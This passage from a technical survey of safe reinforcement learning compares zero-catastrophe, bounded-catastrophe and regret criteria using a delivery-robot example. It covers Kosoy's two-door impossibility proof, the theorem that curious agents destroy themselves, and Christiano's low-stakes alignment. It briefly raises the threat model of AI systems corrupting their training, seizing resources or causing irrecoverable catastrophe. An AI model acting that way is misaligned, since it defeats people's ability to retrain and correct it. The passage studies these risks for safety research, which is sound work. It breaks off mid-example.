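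In an MDP, the damage may come long after the mistake. The robot might turn into a corridor too narrow to leave without hitting a vase, and hit it only several steps later. Castellano and colleagues call a state-action pair unsafe if damage may follow at once, or if the action may lead to a state where every available action is unsafe. Their algorithm first marks the pairs that cause damage when tried. When another pair later leads to a state whose actions are all marked, the algorithm marks that pair too, so the marks spread backwards from the collision.

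The lag, L, is the longest delay before damage can show up. The bound on the expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe state-action pair is proportional to L + 1, so it is ten times as high when damage can come nine steps late as when damage is immediate. The bound also grows with the number of states and actions and with the rarity of the least likely transition. The same bound applies to expected exposure, because the agent can't make more unsafe choices than it takes samples. Each damage event makes the algorithm mark a new pair and never try it again, so there can't be more damage events than pairs.

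The theorem assumes that the algorithm can sample any state and action, which is realistic in a simulator but not for a robot that has fallen down a stairwell. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to avoid walls and an obstacle over two million episodes. Each episode started at a random place and ended after 100 steps, or earlier if the robot hit something. A second agent then used this knowledge to avoid unsafe actions while learning to reach a goal. It succeeded in all 100 test runs, compared with 49 for an ordinary learner after 50,000 training episodes. The comparison doesn't count the collisions the first robot had while learning what to avoid.

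Castellano and colleagues also consider policies that cause at most M units of damage in any run. They add the remaining damage budget to the state and count only an overrun as damage, which turns the problem back into one where no damage is tolerated. The limit applies to the learned policy, and the agent may exceed it while learning. The later paper *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024), which covers deterministic systems, again treats each choice as either safe or unsafe. This helps deal with the fact that the equation for safety, unlike the usual equation for expected reward, can have several solutions.

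### The price of zero mistakes

The robot could avoid breaking any vases by asking the owner whenever it is unsure of the grip. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, study learners that may answer "I don't know" and then see the right answer. A single wrong answer fails the whole run, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. This is a zero-catastrophe criterion for predictions. It also limits the number of "I don't know" answers, to rule out a learner that always asks.

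Their simplest method for a finite list of hypotheses is to answer only when all the remaining ones agree, and otherwise to ask the owner. Every question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so 1,024 hypotheses require at most 1,023 questions. The robot may need all 1,023 if the vases arrive from lightest to heaviest, because each one might be the first to need the firm grip, and each time the owner says "gentle" the robot can rule out only one cut-off. With the same 1,024 cut-offs, the halving algorithm would ask no questions and break at most ten vases.

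Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, show how much a learner gains from being allowed a few mistakes. Suppose the owner will tolerate one broken vase. The robot follows the majority of cut-offs if fewer than 32 disagree, and otherwise asks. Each question removes at least 32 cut-offs, so the robot asks at most 32 times before its mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than 32 cut-offs, and the robot then asks whenever they disagree, so the total stays below 64 questions. The robot can reduce this to about √(2 × 1,024), or 45, by adjusting the threshold as it learns. With k permitted mistakes and |H| hypotheses, the number of questions is at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)).

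Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, give an exact formula for cut-offs. For 1,024 of them, it gives these worst-case totals for the best deterministic learner:

| Broken vases permitted | Broken vases and questions together |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 |
| 5 or more | 10 |

Permitting one mistake saves 979 questions, but permitting a fifth saves only one more. An owner who can replace a vase and values their time therefore has a good reason to permit one or two mistakes. The saving can even be infinite. If there is an endless supply of different vases and at most one needs the firm grip, a robot that may break one vase doesn't need to ask any questions, but no finite number of questions guarantees zero mistakes, because the next new vase might always be the one that needs the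 firm grip.

All these figures depend on the true rule being on the list. Zhang and Chaudhuri also consider the case where the right answers differ from the best hypothesis on up to l examples. They construct an example with a single hypothesis in which no learner that asks a finite number of questions can guarantee fewer than l mistakes. So if the number of exceptions has no limit, such a learner can't guarantee a finite number of mistakes.

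Some recent work weakens the adversary, which injects only some of the examples while the rest come from a fixed distribution. A "don't know" answer counts against the learner only when the example comes from the distribution. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) shows that a learner who doesn't know the distribution may have to make on the order of √T mistakes or √T "don't know" answers that count against it in T rounds. If the learner does know the distribution, *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) guarantees at most two such "don't know" answers on average, with a limit on mistakes that grows as the logarithm of T. This limit grows slowly, but it still exceeds any fixed B if the run is long enough.

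### When the first catastrophe is the last

Counting catastrophes is useless if the first one ends the run. N is then 0 or 1 for every agent, so a bound of B = 1 holds even for a robot that drives into the stairwell on its first delivery. Only B = 0 distinguishes a good agent from a bad one, and that is the zero-catastrophe criterion. The halving algorithm can't help the robot, which would have to survive each mistake to learn from it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* uses "catastrophe" informally for errors like this, which immediately ruin the whole attempt.

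Many real cases lie in between. Suppose each wrong grip has an independent 10% chance of wrecking the robot as well as the vase. The robot then has only a 35% chance of surviving all ten mistakes the halving algorithm permits.

A mistake bound also doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. Littlestone notes that "we cannot say how early the learner will make the mistakes", because the adversary could repeat one example for as long as it likes before presenting something new. A robot that has carried light vases for ten years without an accident may break its first when a heavy one arrives. The owner can still track how many more vases the robot might break. If eight cut-offs are still on the list, it will break at most three more. Castellano and colleagues can also bound the expected time, because in their model the agent decides what to try and eventually tries everything it hasn't ruled out.

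A count of catastrophes also ignores their severity, so a chipped vase counts the same as an injured visitor. Ho and colleagues address severity separately, in a study of controllers for physical systems whose exact dynamics are unknown but belong to a known set. At each step, their method picks a model that fits the data so far and applies a controller that still works if the model is slightly wrong. It changes models only when the current one no longer fits the data. Under their assumptions, the total number of mistakes over an endless run is finite. If the controller meets a further condition, there is also a limit on how far the system can ever stray. An engineer could use this limit to check that even the worst deviation does no lasting harm.

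Supporters of the bounded criterion can reply that many harms are repairable. The owner of a cupboard full of vases can work out what ten cost and decide whether the robot is worth it. For such harms, insisting on zero catastrophes could mean asking up to 1,023 questions to save a few vases.

The reply also covers some harms that are final for one machine, if there are many copies of it. Suppose a thousand delivery robots share everything they learn. If a fall down a stairwell destroys one robot, the other 999 can avoid the mistake, so the run continues and N can exceed 1. A limit of ten lost robots would be 1% of the fleet. This reasoning doesn't extend to the people a machine might hurt. A pedestrian's death is just as final when the car belongs to a large fleet, and Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event we wouldn't accept even once, which rules out allowing any set number of such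 deaths.

The copies also have to learn from one another's mistakes before repeating them. In Littlestone's model, each trial ends before the next begins. If a thousand robots pick up vases of the same weight at the same moment, a single wrong prediction can break a thousand vases. To keep the fleet's total at ten, one robot has to try each doubtful weight first while the others wait for the result.

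## The case for regret

A catastrophe count leaves out how useful the agent is and gives every catastrophe the same weight. Regret, the gap between the reference policy's total reward and the agent's, puts caution and usefulness on one scale, because an agent loses reward by breaking things and by being slow, idle or needlessly careful.

Suppose a reference policy crosses the lobby slowly and earns 1 on each of 10,000 deliveries. A robot that breaks a vase on every tenth delivery, and otherwise does as well, has a regret of 1,000. A robot that always takes the lift has a regret of 2,000. One that never leaves its charging bay has the highest regret, 10,000, even though it meets the zero-catastrophe criterion. An owner who would rather have late parcels than a thousand broken vases can lower the reward for breaking a vase, and can set a far lower reward for injuring a visitor.

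Most learning theory is also stated in terms of regret. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) defines a class of problems as learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret on it. The simplest such class is the bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among K options with unknown average rewards. The best possible worst-case regret over T steps is roughly √(KT). For MDPs with S states and A actions, no algorithm can guarantee regret below about √(DSAT). The diameter D is the average time the quickest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this time is longest.

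### The low-stakes condition

Regret makes most sense as a safety criterion when no single mistake matters much. In *Low Stakes Alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the robot mishandles a new kind of vase, it breaks a few, the owner retrains it on those cases, and the damage is small compared with years of deliveries.

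Christiano also gives a formal version. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and then behaves like an aligned system (one that does what its operators want). Let ρ be the largest possible difference in U_t between two outputs, which is the most that one decision can matter. Let k be the number of steps before the system can learn from new data. The goal is for the system's total utility to be within O(ρk√T) of an aligned system's, meaning that the gap is at most a constant times ρk√T.

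The argument for this bound starts with the loss at each decision, which is the difference in U_t between the aligned output and the actual one. Each step starts from what remains after the previous one, so the intermediate terms cancel and the losses add up to the total regret. If the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, so that small corrections always lead towards the best setting), stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, keeps the total within order ρ√T when k is 1. The loss functions of neural networks aren't convex, and Christiano offers only a heuristic argument for them.

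Suppose breaking a vase loses the robot 1 unit of reward, no action can lose it more, and the robot learns after every delivery. Ignoring constants, the bound for 10,000 deliveries is 100, or 1% of what the reference policy earns. If the robot can also fall down the stairwell, a fall on the first delivery loses all 10,000 units, so ρ is 10,000 and the bound is a million. That is more than the robot can lose, so the bound guarantees nothing.

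Christiano doesn't assume that the real world is low-stakes. The condition would require, for example, that AI systems be unable to corrupt their training or seize resources before people can retrain them. He uses the low-stakes condition to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from the problem of handling catastrophes. Daniel Ziegler, a researcher at Redwood Research, described the second problem in Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He said that even with a perfect training signal, a very intelligent system with some ability to influence the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a few actions.

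AI systems can be dangerous even when the stakes are low. Christiano imagines a world where big changes happen only in tiny pieces over thousands of days, but AI systems still make things steadily worse because humans don't understand any of the pieces. A bound on regret doesn't protect against harm that the reward leaves out.

### Regret from the start and regret from the present position

Whether regret counts the deliveries lost to the fall in the stairwell depends on where the comparison begins. Regret from the start, R_T, is 10,000 for a robot that falls on the first of 10,000 deliveries. Regret from the present position, which Ebtekar and Cohen use, compares the robot with a policy that takes over where it is now, so this regret stops growing after the fall.

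*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* splits regret into two parts by comparing both the mentor's reward and the agent's reward with what the mentor's actions would earn in the states the agent reaches. "Action-based regret" is the reward the agent loses by choosing worse actions than the mentor would in those states. "State-based regret" is the reward it loses by being in worse states than the mentor would have reached. For the fallen robot, action-based regret is 1, for the delivery on which it fell, and state-based regret is the other 9,999.

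The same problem arises in games against an opponent who reacts to the learner. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out that the standard definition of regret uses a strange benchmark: the loss the player would have suffered by secretly playing other actions while the adversary kept reacting to the original ones. They propose "policy regret", which instead uses the loss the player would have suffered if the adversary had reacted to the other actions too.

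They show the difference with an adversary who punishes one particular first move. If the player opens with that move, which happens with probability p, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does. Otherwise, it loses nothing. The player's standard regret is zero, because no later action would have helped, but its expected policy regret over T rounds is about pT. If the robot picks its first route at random from ten, and one of them ends in the stairwell, its expected policy regret over 10,000 deliveries is about 1,000.

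An algorithm can even lower its standard regret by repeatedly playing an action that makes every option equally bad on the next round, because no other option would then have done better. Arora and colleagues write that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

Policy regret can also be low when standard regret is high. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that either one can be sublinear while the other is linear. Suppose a fast trip across the lobby earns a bonus of 0.1, but the owner closes the lobby to a robot that was fast last time. A robot that is always slow does better than one that is always fast, so it has no policy regret against these two alternatives. Its standard regret still grows by 0.1 with every delivery, because the lobby is always open to it and a fast trip would have earned the bonus. Low standard regret is therefore neither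 necessary nor sufficient for a good policy when the environment reacts. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses policy regret for this reason.

### Why a trapped agent counts as optimal

*Asymptotic optimality* is a widely used goal for learning agents that measures performance from the present position. A policy's value at a given history is its expected reward from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between the best possible value and the agent's own value goes to zero over time in every environment considered. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, only the average gap has to go to zero, so the agent may make infinitely many bad mistakes as long as the share of steps with such mistakes goes to zero.

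A robot at the bottom of the stairwell satisfies both definitions. The best possible value from there is zero and the robot's own value is also zero, so the gap between them stays at zero. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent would count as optimal even if it actively chose a policy that led it into an inescapable "hell", and they think the problem is probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps.

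The definition also pushes agents towards traps. An agent that must become optimal in every environment can't give up on an action just because its rewards have been low so far. Lattimore and Hutter use an example with two actions, "up", which always gives a reward of 1/2, and "down", which gives none. In a second environment, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1. An agent that has stopped trying long runs of "down" will never discover which environment it is in. Leike and colleagues conclude that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since it might contain "hidden treasure". Cohen, Catt and Hutter state this precisely in their theorem about curious agents.

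### How resets and reachable states hide the difference

Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control* notes that a reinforcement learner's regret, measured from the start, must be linear in general, because the learner can't always tell from its own experience how well other behaviour would have done. Most sublinear bounds rely on an assumption that removes traps or limits the loss they cause.

One such assumption is that the environment resets after each episode. If someone carries the robot back to its charging bay and repairs it after every ten deliveries, it loses at most ten units of reward from a fall. The reference policy also starts each episode from the charging bay, so the choice between the kinds of regret makes little difference. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, warns that some papers use episodes without the reset. They compare the agent in each episode with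 a policy that starts from the position the agent has reached, so a trap entered in an earlier episode counts as "given". A robot that falls into the stairwell and never gets out can therefore still have sublinear regret.

Another assumption is that the agent can always get from any state to any other. A mistake then sets the agent back by roughly the time it takes to return, which is at most the diameter D. The worst-case regret for MDPs grows with √D, so a building where recovery takes a hundred times as long has ten times the worst-case regret. A true trap, which the agent can never leave, makes D infinite, and a bound that grows with D then places no limit on regret.

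Leike and colleagues use a more general condition, "recoverability". Suppose an agent follows the worst possible policy up to step t and then switches to the best one. The environment is recoverable if, as t grows, the agent's expected value from step t onward approaches what it would have been had it followed the best policy all along. They prove that in a recoverable environment, an asymptotically optimal agent has sublinear regret from the start, as long as its discounting of later rewards meets a few mild conditions. Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment perfectly can have linear regret if it discounts the future. For example, a delivery robot that gives most weight to its next few deliveries might take a shortcut over rough ground and have to make all its later deliveries on damaged wheels.

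In games, an opponent's short memory serves the same purpose. Arora and colleagues consider adversaries who react only to the player's last m actions. Their method repeats each action for a whole batch of rounds, so after the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers only that action. With this method, an algorithm whose standard regret over T rounds is of order √T has a policy regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that means a standard regret of 1,000 and a policy regret of 10,000.

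These assumptions suit a simulator or a practice lobby. Kosoy objects to making them for spacecraft, surgery and rescue work, where a mistake can be fatal and a simulation may not capture everything that matters.

### From regret to a number of catastrophes

Even regret from the start doesn't mention the judge, so a designer has to convert it into a number of catastrophes. Suppose the reference policy never causes one, and each catastrophe costs the agent at least c in reward. Suppose also that the agent never offsets this cost by earning more than the reference policy elsewhere. Then its regret is at least c times the expected number of catastrophes, so

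E[N_T] ≤ R_T / c.

The robot that broke a vase on every perfect-square delivery had a regret of 100 after 10,000 deliveries. Each broken vase added 1 to its regret, so the formula gives a maximum of 100 broken vases, which is exactly how many the robot broke.

Without the condition about offsetting, low regret does not guarantee few catastrophes. Suppose again that fast deliveries earn a bonus of 0.1, but the owner no longer closes the lobby. A robot that makes ten fast deliveries and breaks a vase on the eleventh earns 10 × 1.1 = 11, the same as eleven slow deliveries. If it repeats this pattern, its regret against the slow policy is zero, and it breaks about 900 vases in 10,000 deliveries.

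The obvious remedy is to raise c until no bonus can make up for a vase. This stops the trade, but it doesn't lower the number of catastrophes that a standard regret bound allows. Such bounds assume rewards between 0 and 1. If a catastrophe costs 1,000, the designer first has to divide all rewards by about 1,000 to apply the bound, and then multiply the resulting regret by 1,000 again. A bound of C√T, where C is a constant, therefore becomes C × c × √T, and

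E[N_T] ≤ (C × c × √T) / c = C√T.

The penalty c cancels, as does ρ in Christiano's bound, which has the same form. Over a million steps, √T is 1,000, so the guarantee allows about a thousand catastrophes, up to the constant, whether the penalty for each is 1 or a billion. For a bandit problem with ten routes, √(KT) is about 3,200. The total allowed keeps rising with more steps, even though the average is at most a few catastrophes per thousand steps and keeps falling.

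This is an upper limit, and an agent may do much better. For example, Castellano and colleagues' rule of dropping a route after its first broken vase allows at most one broken vase per unsafe route. But that guarantee comes from a different argument and doesn't follow from regret of order √T alone.

Regret from the start gives a stronger result for catastrophes that end the run, because so much reward is lost if one happens early. Suppose a fall ends all further reward and the robot can't otherwise outdo the reference policy. With a million deliveries planned, a fall in the first half loses at least 500,000 in reward. If total regret is at most 1,000, the probability of such a fall is at most 1,000/500,000, or 0.2%. The bound protects less towards the end of the run. A fall with a thousand deliveries left loses only 1,000, so the bound would allow a robot that is certain to fall at that point.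 The bound also covers only harm that reduces the agent's reward. A delivery robot that cripples a visitor and carries on working loses no future reward unless the designer has put in a penalty, and then the earlier calculation applies.

### When total regret goes to zero

The formula becomes much more useful when total regret is below c, because the expected number of catastrophes is then less than 1, and the probability of at least one catastrophe is at most that number. If R_T is at most δ × c, the agent meets the zero-catastrophe criterion for a run of T steps. Subconstant regret, which goes to zero as the planned horizon grows, eventually falls below any such limit.

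Ignoring constants and setting c to 1, different kinds of regret bound allow these expected numbers of catastrophes:

| Total regret | 10,000 steps | 1 million steps | 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| T^(2/3) | 464 | 10,000 | 215,000 |
| √T | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Constant, e.g. 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| T^(−1/4) | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The first two rows show sublinear regret. Constant regret gives a version of the bounded-catastrophe criterion that limits the expected number of catastrophes. The last row shows subconstant regret, and its figures also limit the probability of at least one catastrophe.

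Plaut and colleagues build their objective so that this conversion needs no penalty, because their payoffs are themselves chances of avoiding catastrophe, which multiply to the chance of getting through the whole run. Their main definition of regret takes the logarithm of the mentor's product and subtracts the logarithm of the agent's. If the mentor gets through with probability M and the agent's regret is R, the agent gets through with probability

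M × e^(−R).

If the mentor never causes a catastrophe, M is 1, and a regret of 0.01 means a 99% chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe. A √T bound would allow a regret of 1,000 over a million steps, which makes sublinear regret useless for this objective because the chance would be e^(−1,000), or practically zero.

The logarithm matters when the mentor isn't perfect. Suppose the mentor has a 0.1% risk of catastrophe at each of 100,000 steps. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe throughout is about e^(−100), and an agent with twice the risk at each step has a chance of about e^(−200). Both chances are so close to zero that subtracting one from the other gives almost no regret, but their logarithms differ by about 100.

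A simpler version adds up the differences in payoff at each step. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* interprets this sum as the total amount of irreversible damage. It fits the formula above with c equal to 1. Because the payoffs measure only risk, no bonus can offset a risk if the mentor is always at least as safe as the agent. Plaut and colleagues prove that, with such a mentor, the sum is at most the logarithmic regret. The logarithmic regret is at most the sum divided by the agent's lowest payoff. If the agent's risk never exceeds 50% at any step, the two differ by at most a factor of two, so if either goes to zero, the other does too.

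Both versions compare the agent with the mentor in the situations the agent meets, much like regret from the present position. They still count a fall into a trap, because the payoff when the agent takes the dangerous action already includes the risk. But if the robot safely reaches a ledge where even the mentor would have a 10% chance of falling, it adds no regret by running that same risk. This problem disappears if the mentor is safe in every situation. Otherwise the guarantee is only relative to the mentor, and an agent with almost no regret may still cause nearly as many catastrophes as the mentor would in its place.

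The product objective also contains no reward for delivering parcels, so it gives up the feature that made regret attractive. An agent can't learn to meet this objective by trial and error because it never sees the payoffs. In real life, it sees whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The algorithms that reach subconstant regret get their information by asking the mentor.

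## Why no learner can be safe without help in an unknown environment

An agent with no mentor and no prior knowledge can find out what an action does only by taking it. If it can't tell a trap from a safe action, it has to guess. Kosoy turned this observation into a proof that uses only two environments.

### Two doors with the labels swapped

In Kosoy's first environment, the agent earns 1 on every step as long as it takes action a. If it takes action b, it moves to another state and earns 0 forever, whatever it does. The second environment is the same, but with a and b swapped. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* calls this kind of choice the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Hutter used an earlier version in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, where the agent's first output determines whether its reward is 1 forever or 0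 forever.

For the delivery robot, a and b could be two unmarked doors, one leading to the offices and the other straight into the stairwell. Suppose the judge counts a fall as a catastrophe. (A judge who goes strictly by what the robot could have known might excuse an unlucky guess, but the robot would still be at the bottom of the stairs.)

Let p be the probability that the robot opens door a. Its policy depends only on the history, which is empty in both environments when it first chooses, so p is the same in both. The robot falls with probability 1 − p if b is the trap and with probability p if a is the trap. These probabilities add to 1, so at least one is a half or more. A robot that tosses a fair coin has a 50% chance of falling in each environment, and no learner has a better worst case.

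More memory or computing power wouldn't help. The robot might make 10,000 safe deliveries before it reaches the two doors, but if everything it saw along the way was equally likely in both environments, it can't use that experience to work out which door is safe. A warning sign helps only if the robot knows what the sign means. Otherwise we can construct another pair of environments, where the same sign marks the trap in one and the safe door in the other.

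If only one of k doors is safe, there are k possible environments. If the robot opens door i with probability p_i, it falls with probability 1 − p_i in the environment where door i is safe. The p_i add up to 1, so these k probabilities average 1 − 1/k, and in at least one environment the robot's chance of falling is at least that high. For ten doors, this is 90%. If instead nine of the ten doors are safe, the same calculation gives 10%, which is still ten times a δ of 1%.

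### The same doors under each criterion

The two-door example rules out the zero-catastrophe criterion for any δ below a half, as well as sublinear regret measured from the start. A reference policy that knows the right door earns T over T steps, while a robot that falls at once earns nothing. In the worse environment the robot falls with probability at least one half, so its expected regret is at least T/2, or 5,000 over 10,000 deliveries.

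The bounded-catastrophe criterion is useful here only if a fall doesn't end the run. Suppose someone repairs the robot after each fall and returns it to the same k doors. The robot can rule out one door per fall, so it falls at most k − 1 times. Hutter's paper contains the matching lower bound. An agent tests at most k − 1 outputs in its first k − 1 attempts, so in some environment all those attempts are wrong.

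With 1,024 doors, a learner can fall up to 1,023 times. The halving algorithm made at most ten mistakes with 1,024 cut-off weights, but here each fall eliminates one door instead of half of them. Trying the doors in random order reduces the average number of falls to about 512 but leaves the worst case unchanged.

This bound depends on the robot meeting the same doors again. Suppose every delivery takes it to a new building with two new doors, and a separate coin toss decides which one is safe. Someone repairs the robot after every fall and tells it which door was right. This doesn't help it choose the next door, because earlier buildings are unrelated to the next one. Plaut and colleagues point out that if the correct action is random and independent at each step, an agent can do no better than guess.

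The robot therefore falls on about half of its deliveries for as long as it runs. Its chance of falling at most ten times is about one in 80,000 over 50 deliveries and zero over an unbounded run. The average loss per delivery stays at a half, so regret also grows linearly.

The argument doesn't depend on the coin tosses. If the robot falls T/2 times on average over all possible sequences of safe doors, at least one fixed sequence makes it fall T/2 times or more on average. The safe doors can therefore be set in advance, without reacting to the robot's choices. The hypotheses include every possible sequence of right answers, so their Littlestone dimension is infinite and there is no mistake bound.

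### When the agent can refuse

A robot is better off if it may leave both doors shut. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can always abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that the policy does well in familiar situations and that the policy's reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from them.

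The agent can avoid every catastrophe by always abstaining, but Liaw and Plaut prove that it can't also guarantee sublinear regret. Suppose that in a run of T rounds, every situation is at distance T from anything familiar. As far as the agent knows, committing could always earn 1, or it could earn 1 − LT. It can find out which is true only by committing. With L = 1 and T = 10,000, a single commitment could lose 9,999, while never committing could forgo 10,000. An agent that commits with some probability can balance the two risks, but its expected regret is still about 5,000 in the worse of the two cases.

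They also show that an agent that commits in the first round, as standard bandit algorithms do, can have an infinite expected loss from that one trial. This can happen when very unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite.

The four cases compare as follows:

| Situation | Zero-catastrophe | Bounded-catastrophe | Sublinear regret from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
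| Two doors, falls are permanent | Impossible for δ below 1/2 | Trivial, since N is at most 1 | Impossible |
| The same k doors, repair after each fall | Impossible for δ below 1 − 1/k | Possible with B = k − 1 | Possible |
| New doors every time, repair after each fall | Impossible for δ below 1/2 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Safe option to abstain, but everything else always unfamiliar | Possible by always abstaining | Possible by always abstaining | Impossible |

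### Why curious agents destroy themselves

Kosoy's robot has to open a door. A robot that already has a safe way of working could leave shut any door it is unsure about, but Cohen and colleagues' theorem about curious agents shows that some learners will open it anyway.

The theorem applies to agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Strong asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret from the start.

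*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes a strongly asymptotically optimal agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. A randomized policy can be, because its probability of exploring can go to zero while it still explores infinitely often, for example if it explores with probability 1/t at step t.

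**Inaccessible events.** The theorem says that for any event, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. Formally, this requires:

- a context, which is a set of finite histories that a program can recognise, and which occurs infinitely often;
- a computable deterministic policy, a number of steps k and a probability ε greater than zero, such that following the policy for k steps from the context always has at least an ε chance of causing the event.

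If no such combination exists, the event has become inaccessible.

Suppose the event is the robot's destruction, the context is "the robot is outside the stairwell door", and the policy is to drive through. Destruction by falling becomes inaccessible if the owner bricks up the doorway or the robot loses its wheels. It also becomes inaccessible if the chance of destruction from every such attempt shrinks towards zero, because ε has to stay fixed and the chance eventually falls below it.

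Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it has become unable to cause its own destruction. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had that ability. But they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would lose a huge amount of ability if it lost every means of destroying itself.

The theorem relies on the No Heaven assumption, which is that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches the maximum of 1. The agent may receive a perfect reward infinitely often, but its rewards can't stay near-perfect forever. Without this assumption, an agent could reach a "heaven" where they do, and it would have no reason to explore further. Cohen and colleagues note that the existing asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated even if the assumption fails.

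A strongly asymptotically optimal agent never stops exploring. Suppose the robot is such an agent, and it passes the stairwell door infinitely often but drives through only n − 1 times. Consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the robot drives through for the nth time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The robot never makes the nth attempt, so it can't tell the two environments apart. In the second environment, the best possible value is 1 each time the robot passes the door, but the robot's own value stays below 1 by a fixed margin because of the No Heaven assumption. The robot therefore isn't strongly asymptotically optimal there. This is a contradiction, because the second environment is computable and a strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in it too.

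Cohen and colleagues extend this from single actions to policies. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent therefore tries every computable policy, for any finite number of steps, infinitely often from every recognisable context that keeps recurring. If each attempt has at least a fixed chance ε > 0 of causing the event, the event is certain to happen eventually.

The same reasoning shows that a learner without help cannot meet the bounded-catastrophe criterion. If the owner replaces every broken vase and the robot always has another chance to knock one over, the robot tries infinitely many times and breaks infinitely many vases.

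For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, only the average gap in value has to go to zero, so the agent can neglect rare opportunities. The theorem for these agents therefore requires the context to occur regularly, meaning on a share of steps that stays above some positive number in the long run. Under the theorem, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. If the stairwell door is open on every tenth delivery, the weakly optimal robot eventually falls or loses that regular opportunity. The theorem does not imply a fall if the door is open only on deliveries whose number is a perfect square, because the share of such deliveries goes to zero.

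Cohen and colleagues also tested Inq and two weakly optimal agents on a simulated 10 × 10 grid, where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. All three explored until they fell into traps.

The theorem gives no time by which this will happen. An agent that explores less and less might do useful work for a very long time first, so the theorem alone can't be used to calculate the risk over 10,000 deliveries. It does imply that an agent that avoids an accessible catastrophe forever can't be asymptotically optimal, and so may be missing something better. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be constantly missing a huge opportunity.

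### Objections to judging by the worst case

One objection is that nobody designs buildings to trick robots. This has some force against the curiosity theorem, whose rival environments include one where a robot gets endless reward for driving into a stairwell for the nth time. A commenter on Cohen's forum post *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal* pointed out that the theorem's agent has to allow for universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The commenter argued that we know they won't change, so we can do well without exploring so exhaustively.

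Cohen replied that we can only be pretty sure about physics, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The commenter is right that a designer can drop the demand for optimality in every computable environment, but Kosoy's problem remains. It arises with just two ordinary environments that the agent can't tell apart, even if no one is trying to trick it.

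A second objection is that most reasonable actions are reversible. If all of them are, an agent can learn by trial and error. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) proves this for any countable class of "value-stable" environments, roughly those where an agent can get back to the best long-run reward after a bad start. A single policy can achieve an average reward that approaches the best possible in every environment in the class. Under a weaker recoverability condition, a policy can come close to the best average again and again, but it may not stay there.

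If most but not all actions are reversible, the risk depends on how many unfamiliar actions the agent tries. If one in 500 of them is a trap, an agent that tries 2,000 has a 98% chance of getting trapped.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that a wrong assumption about traps is worse than most modelling errors. An algorithm designed for normally distributed noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has another distribution, but one designed on the assumption that every mistake is recoverable may fail catastrophically because it ignores that possibility. They add that parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe to explore, so that a child may break an arm but not a neck. Everyday life may therefore seem more reversible than it would to an agent with nobody looking after it.

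### What a good prior can do

The strongest objection is that real agents start with some knowledge. A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, which gives each possible environment a probability, and updates it as it learns. Wei Dai, commenting on Cohen's post, asked why designers shouldn't aim for the agent that does best on average under its prior, instead of an asymptotically optimal one.

Such an agent can decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. We can adapt an example from Cohen and colleagues to a robot choosing between its usual route through the building and a short cut. The usual route always earns a reward of 0.5. The short cut earns 0 while it is closed and 1 once it opens, but it may never open. The robot assigns a probability of 1/2 to the short cut never opening and 1/4 to it already being open, and spreads the rest over later opening dates. Each future reward counts 0.9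 times as much as the one before.

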